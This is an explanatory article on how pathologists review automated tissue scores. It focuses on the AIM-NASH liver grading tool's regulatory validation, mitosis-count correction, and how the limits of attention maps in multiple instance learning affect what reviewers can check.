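# Human review of automated scores in computational pathology: how oversight depends on training and deployment mode

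## How a slide becomes a score and where a pathologist can intervene

Computational pathology uses software to analyse digital images of tissue. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, have long examined thin stained slices through a microscope. Scanners now turn those slices into image files, from which software can compute a number or grade called an automated score. Some of these scores determine which drug a patient receives or whether the patient may join a clinical trial. According to *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025), a pathologist still makes the final decision in most cases. How much that pathologist can contribute depends on how developers trained the software, which determines what there is to check, and on how the laboratory runs it, which determines when the pathologist sees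 the score.

### One lung biopsy, from glass to cut-off

The choice of first drug for a patient with advanced lung cancer depends on which gene alterations the tumour carries, and a laboratory can only find those reliably if the tissue sample contains enough tumour cells. Tests that cover many genes at once generally need 20% to 30% tumour cells, according to *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues, 2025). A person or a program therefore has to estimate the tumour cell percentage, which is the share of all nucleated cells that are tumour cells.

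Technicians fix the tissue in formaldehyde to stop it decaying, embed it in paraffin wax and cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They then stain a slice, routinely with haematoxylin and eosin, which turns nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. An immunohistochemical stain instead uses an antibody to turn one chosen protein brown. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, list the flaws that preparation can introduce, including folds, air bubbles and uneven colour. Pathologists have a lot of room to intervene at this stage. They can usually have the cover glass of an unfit slide redone or order a fresh slice from the block, whereas software typically has to work on whatever file it receives. Some losses cannot be repaired, such as tissue that nobody sampled or a structure that lies at the wrong angle in the wax.

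A scanner then produces a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital scan of the complete slide. For a large sample, the image can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and 10 gigabytes. If part of the scan is out of focus, someone has to notice and ask for a new one. Some laboratories use a separate quality-control program to detect and exclude bad slides or regions. The pathologist then needs to know what the program excluded.

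A whole-slide image is too large for most models to process at once, so the software finds the tissue, discards the empty glass and cuts the rest into square tiles. A slide 100,000 pixels wide and high would give about 9,500 tiles, each 1,024 pixels wide and high, if tissue covered all of it. Simple methods of finding tissue work poorly on pale or fatty tissue, and any tissue they miss is left out of the score. A pathologist can spot the omission if the software outlines the area it analysed. Some tools also let the pathologist draw the region by hand.

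The software next identifies the cells to be scored. The program that Hatanaka and colleagues tested, made by the Japanese company NEC, locates each nucleus and classifies the cell as tumour or non-tumour. Its developers trained it on more than 212,000 annotated cells. Programs of this kind can display the result as an overlay, a coloured layer on the slide image that shows which cells or regions the software recognised. A pathologist's review helps most at this step. For instance, HER2, a protein that guides treatment in breast cancer, is often abundant in ductal carcinoma in situ, a precursor lesion, but Dammak and colleagues point out that the finding is irrelevant there. A program that counts precursor cells as invasive cancer will produce a wrong score even when the staining is good. A pathologist who sees these ducts coloured in the overlay can exclude them.

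The software then calculates the score from its cell counts. If it has found 300 tumour cells among 1,200 nucleated cells, the tumour cell percentage is 25%. A pathologist can check this figure by recounting a small field, though hardly anyone would recount a whole slide. Other models convert each tile into a list of numbers, combine the lists across the slide and output a single probability, sometimes with an attention map of the tiles that were weighted most. Because these models do not count cells, a pathologist cannot check their output by recounting.

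The last step is to compare the score with a cut-off. A tumour proportion of 25% is enough for a gene test that needs 20% but not for one that needs 30%. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* explains that after an overestimate the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation, while an underestimate may send the patient for a needless second biopsy. A pathologist who sees a value close to the cut-off can re-examine the slide, choose another block, or treat a negative gene result with suspicion.

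Some cut-offs are used to predict whether a tumour will respond to a particular drug. *What practicing pathologists and oncologists should know* (Montezuma, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a score for TROP2, the protein that the lung cancer drug datopotamab deruxtecan targets. The software measures how dark the brown stain is in each tumour cell's membrane and in its cytoplasm (the cell body around the nucleus), then divides the membrane value by the sum of the two, so a cell with equal staining in both gets 0.5. The tumour falls in the favourable group if at least 75% of its cells have a ratio of 0.56 or lower. In the TROPION-PanTumor01 trial, 32.7% of patients in that group responded to the drug, compared with 10.3% of the others, but researchers identified the group within the same trial, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

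Montezuma and colleagues hold that no human observer can measure these ratios objectively across thousands of cells. A pathologist can verify that the software found the tumour and can order a new stain, but has to trust the ratio itself. At sign-out, when the pathologist finalises the report and takes responsibility for it, the two remaining options are to reject the score or to request an orthogonal test, a different kind of test that measures the same property independently, if one exists.

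With other stains and other targets, much the same steps yield the other scores in common use:

- Mitotic count: the number of dividing cells in a set area, usually where they are densest; it helps to predict the course of breast cancer and other tumours.
- HER2: how strongly cancer cells stain for this growth-factor receptor, on a scale from 0 to 3+; it guides drugs aimed at HER2.
- PD-L1: the share of cells that stain for a protein that dampens the immune attack on a tumour; it guides immunotherapy.
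- Prostate grade: how far the glands of a prostate cancer have lost their normal structure, in five ISUP grades (after the International Society of Urological Pathology); it helps to decide how aggressively to treat.
- Liver activity score and fibrosis stage: for the inflammatory form of fatty liver disease (MASH, formerly NASH), the sum of fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3) and "ballooning", the swelling of damaged liver cells (0–2), plus a separate stage for scarring from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis.

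### Disagreement between readers

A major reason to automate scoring is that visual scores vary with the person who reads the slide. Counting is also slow, and pathologists are in short supply.

Hatanaka and colleagues compared local pathologists' estimates of tumour cell percentage with the consensus of three specialists, using samples from 204 lung cancer patients in Japan. The two figures differed by more than 20 percentage points in 41 samples, a fifth of the total. In one case the local pathologist estimated 80%, the panel 20% and the NEC software 25%. The software agreed somewhat more closely with the panel than the local pathologists did (intraclass correlation coefficients of 0.652 and 0.588, where 1 means identical readings), but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The software also had its own bias, giving a lower figure than the panel in about half of the samples, whereas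 the local pathologists gave a higher one in half.

For scores that come in grades, researchers usually report weighted kappa. It measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce, and it counts a wide gap as worse than a narrow one. With linear weights, a gap of one grade costs one penalty point and a gap of two grades costs two:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed penalty}}{\text{penalty expected by chance}}$$

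Suppose two pathologists each grade ballooning (0, 1 or 2) in the same 20 biopsies. They agree on 13, differ by one grade on 6 and by two grades on 1. With a penalty of one point per grade of difference, the observed penalty is 6 + 2 = 8. Each pathologist gave grade 0 to five biopsies, grade 1 to ten and grade 2 to five. If their readings were unrelated, we would expect a one-grade gap in 10 biopsies and a two-grade gap in 2.5, for a penalty of 10 + 5 = 15. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 8/15, or about 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 20 biopsies give 0.44 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.50 if the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so kappas from different studies are not always comparable.

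Real liver pathologists agree about as well as this invented pair. In *Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials* (2020), three specialists independently read 678 biopsies from a drug trial. Their linearly weighted kappas were 0.609 for fat, 0.517 for ballooning, 0.484 for fibrosis and 0.328 for inflammation. One pathologist's reading had qualified every patient for the trial, but for 46.3% of them, at least one of the three specialists judged that the biopsy did not meet the entry criteria. In simulations, unreliability of this kind reduced a trial's chance of detecting a real drug effect from over 90% to as low as 40%.

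Experts who work together can agree more closely, at least on some features. *Association of Histologic Disease Activity With Progression of Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* reports kappas of 0.75 for fibrosis but only 0.46 for inflammation among the pathology committee of the research network behind the scoring system. Disagreement can also be systematic. In *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease*, a study of 150 patients, local pathologists diagnosed the inflammatory form in 54% and two central specialists in 34%.

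Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings, though sources differ on how much. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) calls this self-agreement suboptimal for many of the liver features. *Inter-observer and Intra-observer Agreement in Pathological Evaluation of Non-alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, in which pathologists reread the same biopsies after two months, found it acceptable for every feature and lowest for inflammation.

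These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Shah points out in *Liver Biopsy Reads*, a set of conference slides, that two readers who make the same mistake still raise kappa. In *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis*, two pathologists and a trainee estimated tumour cell percentages. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 (with squared penalties), while their agreement with the true percentage was between 0.26 and 0.28. Software can remove the variation between readers, since a fixed program should give the same score each time it runs on the same file. Whether that score is right depends partly on what the developers used as the right answer in training.

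### How developers train a tool and how a laboratory runs it

In supervised training, developers give a model labeled examples and adjust it until its output matches the labels, which here come mostly from pathologists. The NEC cell classifier is a supervised model. Weakly supervised training uses only one label for a whole slide or patient. For example, the label may record that a lymph node contains cancer but not where, so the model has to learn which tiles go with the label.

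Outcome-trained models are supervised models whose labels are patient outcomes or laboratory results, such as survival time or whether DNA sequencing found a mutation, rather than pathologists' readings. Training on these labels avoids copying pathologists' errors but introduces others, because some patients drop out of follow-up. Many outcome-trained models are also weakly supervised, because a label such as survival time can't be tied to a specific spot on a slide.

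Unsupervised training searches unlabelled images for recurring patterns, for instance by grouping similar regions. People then have to work out what the groups mean. Self-supervised training also starts from unlabelled images but creates a task from them, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. It often forms the first stage of a larger model. Zabihollahy and colleagues class self-supervised training as a type of unsupervised learning, while Pantanowitz, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Nongenerative Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, class it as a special kind of supervised learning.

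Apart from how they are trained, models can be deployed in two main modes, and one hospital can use both. *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology* (Angeloni, Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting 16 models to the laboratory system of a hospital in Caltagirone, Italy. In user-directed deployment, the pathologist chooses the case, region or tool and starts the analysis; at Caltagirone, they pick a model from a menu. In fully automated deployment, the analysis runs from scan to score without user action; at Caltagirone, each newly scanned slide triggers the models that fit its tissue type and stain.

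"Unsupervised" can mean that a model was trained without labels or that software runs with no pathologist present. The European Medicines Agency reports a test of the liver scoring tool AIM-NASH "without supervision of a pathologist", but AIM-NASH is a supervised model because its developers trained it on pathologists' annotations and scores.

"Fully automated" is just as ambiguous. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) applies the term to models that learn their own image features rather than relying on measurements defined by an engineer. In deployment, it means only that nobody has to act between scan and score. The automatic mode at Caltagirone fits that description, but its results still go to pathologists, who can open them next to the slide. Release without review, where a laboratory reports or acts on a score without a pathologist checking that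 case, is a separate decision.

Any kind of training can go with either kind of deployment. Some of the combinations below are hypothetical.

| Training | User-directed | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on pathologists' labels | A breast tumour detector that a pathologist starts from a menu (Angeloni and colleagues) | A prostate tumour detector that runs on each new prostate slide (Angeloni and colleagues) |
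| Weakly supervised and outcome-trained | A model that predicts *BRAF* gene mutations, started after a diagnosis of bowel cancer (Angeloni and colleagues) | Hypothetical: the same *BRAF* model, set to run on every new bowel slide |
| Unsupervised or self-supervised | Hypothetical: a tool that groups similar regions on a slide the pathologist has chosen | Hypothetical: a detector that flags unusual tissue on every new scan |

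## Scores learned from pathologists' labels and how they are reviewed

A model trained on pathologists' labels gives scores on the scales pathologists already use, so a reviewer can grade the slide by eye and compare. The result depends on the rules of the review and on whether the reviewer sees tissue differently from the people who labelled the training slides. Drug regulators in Europe and the United States have both examined one such model, the liver scoring tool AIM-NASH, which its maker PathAI now calls AIM-MASH AI Assist. It grades fat, inflammation and ballooning and stages fibrosis in biopsies from drug trials. In February 2025 the European Medicines Agency accepted (formally, "qualified") it as an aid to a single pathologist for admitting patients to trials and for measuring whether a drug has worked.

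### From outlined cells to a grade

AIM-NASH produces its scores in two stages. The first uses convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image and learn which patterns of colour and texture go with which label. Pathologists outlined fat droplets, ballooned cells, inflammation and scar tissue on slides from completed trials, and PathAI cut the outlined areas into roughly 500,000 small patches for training. The trained networks label every pixel on a slide. One finds folds, blur and other artefacts so the software can exclude those areas. The others label the tissue on two slides, one stained with haematoxylin and eosin and the other with trichrome, which makes scar tissue stand out.

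The pathologists also outlined tissue that resembles a scored feature but does not count towards the score, such as the normal fibrous tissue just under the liver's capsule. According to *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024), PathAI added biopsies from patients with hepatitis B or a bile duct disease partly to train the networks on such look-alikes. The company's own pathologists checked about a tenth of each annotator's early work. If they judged many of an annotator's outlines of a feature to be wrong, the company dropped all of that annotator's outlines of that feature.

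The second stage uses a graph neural network. The software groups the labelled pixels into clusters, links the clusters into a graph and feeds it to the network, which can then use the location of each feature as well as its amount. Location matters most for fibrosis, because the higher stages depend on whether scars join up across the liver. PathAI trained the network by pairing each graph with the grade that a specialist had given the whole slide. It used 1,530 slide images for fat, inflammation and ballooning and 1,292 for fibrosis.

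The network outputs a number on a continuous scale, and the software converts it to a grade. For fat, a number from 0 to 1 becomes grade 0, one from 1 to 2 becomes grade 1, and so on. Biopsies at 1.95 and 2.05 therefore get different grades although their scores barely differ.

Because specialists grade the same biopsy differently, the designers gave each of them a correction term. During training, the model predicts the grade that pathologist *j* gives slide *i* as

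$$\text{grade}_{ij} \approx f(\text{slide}_i) + b_j$$

where *f* depends only on the slide and *b* is the pathologist's personal leaning. If one grader tends to score ballooning 0.4 points higher than the others do, the model can put the 0.4 into that person's *b*. When the tool runs in a trial, it leaves out *b* and reports *f* alone.

The European Medicines Agency says ten specialists supplied these grades. Iyer and colleagues say five did, and add that each first had to pass a test on 20 biopsies that three experts had already graded. For the outlines, the agency reports 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, while Iyer and colleagues report 103,579 annotations by 59 pathologists. The two accounts may describe different versions of the tool, but neither explains the differences.

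### Accepting or rejecting a score

By the time the trial's pathologist reviews a case, the software has already scored it. Under the workflow that the European Medicines Agency agreed to, the review then runs as follows:

1. The pathologist decides whether the sample, the stain and the scan are good enough to grade, and can ask for a new stain or scan.
2. The pathologist looks for anything the four scores do not cover, such as signs of a different liver disease.
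3. The pathologist examines the slides, with the overlay switched on or off, and compares each score with their own reading.
4. If every score lies within one point of that reading, the pathologist records agreement and signs out the case. If a score is two or more points away, the pathologist rejects it and the case goes to a second pathologist for consensus. Should the two fail to agree, the first pathologist's scores are final.

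PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), a set of answers to the European regulator, states that the software always returns a score if there is tissue on the slide, although it failed on seven blurred slides in the largest validation study. The training material also lacked some things found on real slides, including tissue from other organs, biopsies broken into many fragments and slides with hardly any usable tissue. The regulator considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a pathologist always takes part. That reasoning holds only if the pathologist begins by checking for such problems, before turning to the scores.

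The one-point tolerance in the last step limits when the pathologist can reject a grade. Ballooning is graded 0, 1 or 2, so if the software gives a 1, no reading can be two points away. The pathologist can then reject the grade because the sample is poor or another disease is present, but not because the grade looks wrong. In one of the validation studies, 1 was the most common ballooning grade, and the reference panel gave it to 49% of samples.

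One point can decide whether a patient enters a trial. Many trials require an activity score of at least 4, with at least 1 point each for fat, inflammation and ballooning. Suppose the software gives 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4, and the pathologist agrees about the fat and inflammation but sees no ballooned cells. The pathologist's total is 3, which would exclude the patient, but the software's score stands because they disagree by only one point, so the patient enters. In principle, the two totals could differ by 3 points, one for each feature, without the pathologist rejecting any score. The same problem arises at the end of a trial, since a common measure of success is a one-stage improvement in fibrosis.

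The tolerance is deliberate because liver pathologists often differ from one another by a point. If each of them could overrule the software by a point, the variation that the tool is meant to remove would return. The European Medicines Agency accepted this reasoning but noted that a trial could end up with most slides scored essentially by software and the rejected ones by two people. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on which scores they use for the rejected slides.

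In practice, reviewers have rejected very few scores. The agency's opinion gives no exact rate but describes the number so far as negligible. It reports that in the main validation study, pathologists differed from the software by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. Two-grade differences ranged from 0.27% of cases for fat to 1.83% for fibrosis, or about 4 to 26 biopsies if the rates refer to the whole study. So for every score that a reviewer could reject, there were at least eight or so that the reviewer would have graded differently but had to accept. These reviewers could see the software's score, which may have moved their own grades closer to it, so fully independent readings might have differed more often.

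### The software alone and the software with a reviewer

PathAI tested the complete workflow on 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two liver specialists set a reference grade for each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. Eight other pathologists graded the slides by eye, with at least three grading each biopsy, and six pathologists reviewed the software's scores under the protocol. PathAI measured each method's agreement with the reference using a linearly weighted kappa. It aimed to show that assisted reading was non-inferior to manual reading, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa (assisted minus manual) lay entirely above −0.1. If the interval lay entirely above zero, assisted reading was superior.

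It was superior for inflammation, where kappa was 0.123 higher (interval 0.069 to 0.173), and for ballooning, where it was 0.150 higher (0.104 to 0.194). For fat and fibrosis the differences were close to zero, so the European Medicines Agency concluded only that assisted reading was non-inferior. PathAI also compared the software's raw output with the same reference grades. These are the kappas for all three methods:

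| Feature | Pathologists by eye | Software alone | Software with a pathologist's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The standalone and assisted figures are almost identical, and they had little room to differ because reviewers could replace fewer than 2% of the scores under this protocol. Fibrosis shows the only visible gain, 0.017, and is also the feature with the most two-grade disagreements. Even this gain may partly reflect the choice of slides, because the assisted figure covers 23 fewer fibrosis slides than the standalone one. The study is therefore good evidence that the software's grades for two features are closer to an expert panel's than a typical pathologist's are, but poor evidence that the reviewer makes the grades more accurate. Reviewers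 may still have helped by withholding scores from unfit slides or by spotting another disease, but a kappa calculated on gradable slides doesn't measure either benefit.

Reviewers who used the tool also agreed with one another almost perfectly. On 79 slides that several of them read, their kappas were at least 0.906 for every feature and 1 for inflammation. When pathologists read by eye, kappas between pairs ranged from −0.047 to 0.466 for inflammation, so some pairs did no better than chance. The improvement is valuable in a trial, where inconsistent reading can hide a drug's effect. But it doesn't show that the scores are correct, because reviewers who all accept the same score will agree even if it is wrong.

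The FDA (2025), the US drug regulator, qualified the tool in December 2025 and described the evidence more modestly. According to its notice, assisted readings and individual pathologists' readings were "similar" in how they compared with expert consensus. The notice gives no figures, so any explanation of the difference between the two agencies' accounts is partly guesswork. Most likely they summarised different parts of the same result. The study's main aim was to show non-inferiority on all four features, and "similar" fairly describes a tool that passes such a test. The European opinion also reports the superiority test for each feature. It is also possible that the FDA found the superiority less convincing.

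There is some reason to doubt this for inflammation. PathAI had earlier tested the software without a reviewer on 607 samples, and it was superior only for ballooning (0.597 against 0.430 for pathologists). For inflammation, the software scored 0.412 and the pathologists 0.402. In the larger study, the software came out ahead because the pathologists' score fell to 0.297 while its own hardly changed. PathAI attributed the change to the larger and more varied set of biopsies in the second study, and the European agency accepted this explanation.

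Comparing the tool with individual pathologists is also a lenient test. In a trial, AIM-NASH and one reviewer may replace a panel of three, so the European Medicines Agency asked how the tool would compare with a panel. PathAI treated the combined grades of the pathologists who had read by eye as a second panel. Assisted reading was again non-inferior, although it agreed with the reference slightly less than the second panel did.

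The overall kappas also obscure a weakness in mild disease. In separating fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from higher stages, assisted reading had a kappa 0.042 lower than manual reading, and the confidence interval for the difference extended to −0.129, beyond the margin of 0.1. The tool tended to assign more biopsies to stages 2 and 3 than pathologists did. It correctly identified those stages more often (by 9.3 percentage points) but correctly ruled them out less often (by 8.6 points). Many trials recruit patients at these stages, so using AIM-NASH would admit more patients who qualify but also more who don't. Only 0.9% of biopsies in the study had no fibrosis, so accuracy for this group is very uncertain.

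Scanning is another source of error, because a new scan of the same slide may get a different score. When technicians rescanned slides on one scanner on three different days, the software's grades matched 93% to 96% of the time. Across three sites with different scanners and operators, they matched 85% to 91% of the time. Pairs of pathologists agreed far less often, giving the same grade in 45% to 70% of cases. However, a reviewer who sees only one scan cannot tell whether another would have produced a different grade.

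Differences of this size can change the result of a trial. In a re-analysis of a pegbelfermin trial, the software's scores showed a statistically significant effect of the drug and the pathologists' scores did not. In a trial of semaglutide in patients with cirrhosis, the software found fewer responders than the pathologists in both the treated and the placebo group. Iyer and colleagues re-scored the ATLAS trial and found that fibrosis had improved in 27% of patients on a drug combination, compared with 19% according to the trial's own pathologist. But the odds of improvement were 2.2 times as high on the combination as on placebo with both sets of scores, so the software had also found more responders in the placebo group. All of these re-analyses used the software without a reviewer. The European Medicines Agency was reassured that the changes went in both directions, which makes a systematic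 bias in favour of drugs unlikely but does not show which scores were right in any one trial.

### Checking the overlay

The AIM-NASH overlay shows the pixel labels from the first stage, so a pathologist can see which cells the software labeled as ballooned and judge whether they are. The overlay does not show how the graph network turned those cells into a grade of 1 rather than 2. To check the grade, the pathologist has to grade the slide and compare the two grades.

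PathAI tested the overlay on half-millimetre squares of tissue, 160 for each feature. Three liver pathologists judged whether the overlay had coloured enough of the feature in each square. The company had set a target that the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate must exceed 85%. The overlays for fat, inflammation, fibrosis and artefacts all passed. The ballooning overlay succeeded in 87% of squares but missed the target because its interval ran from 83% to 91%. None of the overlays coloured too much tissue too often.

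The ballooning overlay failed, but the three pathologists rated it differently. Two found it adequate in 96% and 94% of squares, and the third in only 72%. PathAI found that the third pathologist counted some cells as ballooned that neither the other two nor the software recognised. Ballooned cells are hard to define. All three pathologists saw them in just 55% of the squares where at least one did. The European Medicines Agency noted that the study had formally failed but accepted the overlay as an extra aid for someone who also reads the slide.

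Pathologists in the main validation study rated how useful they found the overlay, and between 40% and 50% of their ratings were neutral. They rated it useful or very useful in about 35% of cases for fat and fibrosis and 44% for ballooning. They valued it most for ballooning, the feature on which it had performed worst, presumably because ballooned cells are the hardest to find unaided. A reviewer who relies on the overlay to find these cells may well overlook the ones it misses.

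### Correcting individual cells

A pathologist who spots a wrongly coloured cell in AIM-NASH can take it into account when judging the grade, but the protocol has no step for correcting the cell and recalculating. Programs that count objects can include such a step. *Breast cancer survival prediction using an automated mitosis detection pipeline* (Stathonikos, Aubreville and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs in the background on every breast slide at the University Medical Centre Utrecht and looks for mitoses, or dividing cells. The program, a supervised model trained on a public collection of labelled images, gives each candidate cell a probability, keeps those above a cut-off and finds the 2 mm² of tumour that contain the most. The pathologist sees thumbnails of the candidates and can drag a wrong one from "mitosis" to "negative" or back. The program then searches again for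 the densest area, so a correction can change where the mitoses are counted as well as how many there are.

The thumbnails include candidates that the program has rejected. If reviewers saw only the accepted cells, they could delete false ones but not rescue missed ones, and corrections could only push the count down. To decide which rejected candidates to show, the program uses a second, more generous cut-off. Both cut-offs come from a measure called the F-score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged cells that really are dividing) and recall *R* (the share of dividing cells that the program flags):

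$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, false positives and missed cells carry equal weight, so a cut-off with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, as does one with the values swapped. With β = 2, missed cells weigh more heavily, and the first cut-off scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. The program counts cells that clear the cut-off with the best F₁. It shows cells that clear only the cut-off with the best F₂ but labels them "negative". Stathonikos and colleagues chose this display to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an answer one has already seen. Pathologists see cells that miss both cut-offs only if they search the slide.

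One experienced pathologist, an author of the study, reviewed every candidate in the tumour area in 30 cases to test what correction achieves. The researchers compared the results with the mitotic counts in the patients' original reports, which pathologists had made at the microscope. The correlation with the original reports rose from 0.40 before correction to 0.505 after it. Kappa, calculated on the three-level mitosis score that goes into the tumour's grade, rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

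Thirty cases are too few to show how large the gain is. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about 0.05 to 0.66 for the first correlation and 0.18 to 0.73 for the second. Because both correlations come from the same cases, the overlap between these intervals somewhat overstates the uncertainty about the gain, but the study includes no test of the difference. The 30 cases were also unusual. Across all 912 patients, the uncorrected program had a kappa of 0.50 with the original reports, so correction raised a low figure to slightly below the program's unaided result for the whole group.

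Even a large and certain gain would show only that correction brings the program's count closer to an earlier human count, which has errors of its own. Pathologists differ over which cells are dividing and where on the slide to count, and the first pathologist may have picked a less active area. Suppose the original report has 6 mitoses, the program finds 10 and the reviewer strikes out 4. The two counts now match, but if the 4 were real, the corrected count is less accurate, and the tumour has dropped from the middle score (8 to 14 mitoses) to the lowest (7 or fewer). A reviewer who follows the same conventions as the original pathologist will tend to raise agreement whether those conventions are good or bad.

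Survival can be used to test the scores without relying on anyone's count. In the full group of 912, patients whose tumours had the highest mitosis score in the original report died at 3.26 times the rate of those with the lowest. For the program's uncorrected scores, the ratio was 3.13 or 3.07, depending on how it chose the area. After adjustment for age, tumour size and lymph node status, the original score was the stronger predictor of survival (4.26 against 2.35 and 2.18), but the confidence intervals overlap, and Stathonikos and colleagues regard the methods as comparable. They did not compare survival for corrected and uncorrected scores, and 30 patients would have been too few, so we don't know whether the pathologist's corrections made the counts more useful for predicting survival.

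### Errors that reviewers share with the labels

A reviewer can catch an error only if it looks wrong to them. Almost any pathologist will notice when software mistakes a fold in the tissue for a scar. But if the software has learned a habit from the pathologists who labelled its training data, a reviewer with the same habit will grade the slide the same way and accept the score.

The correction for individual leanings in AIM-NASH does not solve this. It works by comparing graders with one another, so it can pick up only the ways in which they differ. For any constant *c*,

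$$f(\text{slide}_i) + b_j = \left[f(\text{slide}_i) + c\right] + \left[b_j - c\right]$$

and both sides predict exactly the same grades. If all the graders score ballooning half a point too high, nothing in the training data reveals it, and the half point can stay in *f*, the part that the tool reports. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the model did not take over any one pathologist's bias and learned to grade in line with a consensus. That is a fair claim, but it leaves open whether the consensus is right.

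PathAI's quality checks may even have made shared habits more likely. The company tested prospective graders against the consensus of three experts and dropped outlines that its own pathologists thought were wrong. It chose the panel members who set the reference grades based on their experience with the disease and their earlier work for the company. These are reasonable ways to keep out careless work, but they also mean that the labels and the reference grades come from people selected in similar ways. Trial reviewers come from the same specialty.

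Suppose the software misgrades 20 biopsies out of 100. Any pathologist would notice 8 of these errors, but the other 12 repeat a habit of its labellers. A reviewer with the same habit can correct at most 8. If the reviewer corrects all 8 and the panel that sets the reference grades also has the habit, the panel will count the other 12 as correct, and review will appear to have removed every error.

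Nobody knows how many errors of this kind AIM-NASH makes, but its measured accuracy seems to depend on which pathologists it is compared with. PathAI told the European regulator that a panel of two conservative pathologists may agree on lower ballooning scores than a panel of two less conservative ones. For inflammation, the software's kappa was 0.67 in the paper by Iyer and colleagues, 0.50 in a later check before the company fixed the model, and about 0.42 in the two validation studies. The slides also differed, so the panels may not explain all of the variation. The pathologist who rejected so much of the ballooning overlay is a more direct example. This pathologist was the only one of three to count those cells as ballooned and so appears to be the one in error, but the study had no independent way to tell whether the cells were ballooned. If they were, the software and the other two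 pathologists made the same mistake, which only an outsider could detect.

Evidence other than pathologists' readings can help settle such questions. Iyer and colleagues compared the software's continuous scores with other tests from the ATLAS trial, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.52 between the fat score and fat measured by magnetic resonance imaging, and 0.33 between the fibrosis score and liver stiffness. In another trial, the continuous fibrosis score also had some ability to predict which patients with stage 3 fibrosis would progress to cirrhosis. Given one patient who progressed and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

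The outside evidence is weaker for the other two features. The inflammation score had a correlation of 0.13 with C-reactive protein, a general marker of inflammation in the blood, and the ballooning score had a correlation of 0.16 with a measure of long-term blood sugar. Neither blood test measures what happens in liver cells, so these low correlations do not show that the grades are wrong. But they do mean that almost all the evidence for AIM-NASH's accuracy on inflammation and ballooning, the features on which it outperformed individual pathologists, comes from the judgement of other pathologists.

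## Scores learned without pathologists' labels and what remains to be checked

Training on gene tests, survival times or unlabelled images keeps pathologists' scoring habits out of the labels, but it can also take away the reviewer's simplest check, which is to score the slide independently. A pathologist who doubts a grade from AIM-NASH can grade the biopsy and compare, but nobody can read a ten-year risk of relapse from a slide by eye. How much a reviewer can check depends mainly on what the score is meant to measure, and less on how developers trained the model.

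### One label for a whole slide

A weakly supervised model learns from a single label per slide. Song, Jaume and colleagues (2024) warn in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* that copying this label onto every tile makes the tile labels very unreliable when only a small part of the slide matters, as with a metastasis in a lymph node. Multiple instance learning therefore attaches the label to the whole set of tiles. One network turns each tile into a list of numbers, a pooling step combines these into one list for the slide, and a last layer turns that list into a score.

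The most popular way to pool is attention, a weighted average whose weights the model learns. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), by Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, proposed it in this form:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Here *h*ₖ is the list of numbers for tile *k*, and *s*ₖ is a relevance value that a small network calculates from that list. The weights *a*ₖ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The result, *z*, is the list of numbers for the slide.

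In a simple example, a slide has three tiles, each described by two numbers. If the tiles' relevance values are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last layer in this example subtracts the second number from the first.

| Tile | Weight | Tile's numbers | First minus second | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
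| A | 0.6 | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | (4, 0) | +4 | +1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | (3, 1) | +2 | +0.2 |

The slide's list is *z* = (2.1, 1.3) and its score is 0.8, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 69%. Tile A is the only tile that lowers the score. Without it, the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25 and the probability rises to 97%. Yet an attention map would colour tile A brightest, and a pathologist would probably take it for the main evidence of cancer.

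A high weight shows that the model used a tile, but not whether the tile raised or lowered the score, because weights are never negative and the direction is set only in the last layer. With a last layer as simple as this one, developers could display each tile's signed contribution instead. If several layers follow the pooling step, the score is harder to divide into contributions from individual tiles.

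The colours can also mislead on a healthy slide. The weights sum to 1, so some tile always has the highest weight. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes a common display method that rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 within each slide, so the top tile on a healthy slide gets the same colour as the top tile on a cancerous one.

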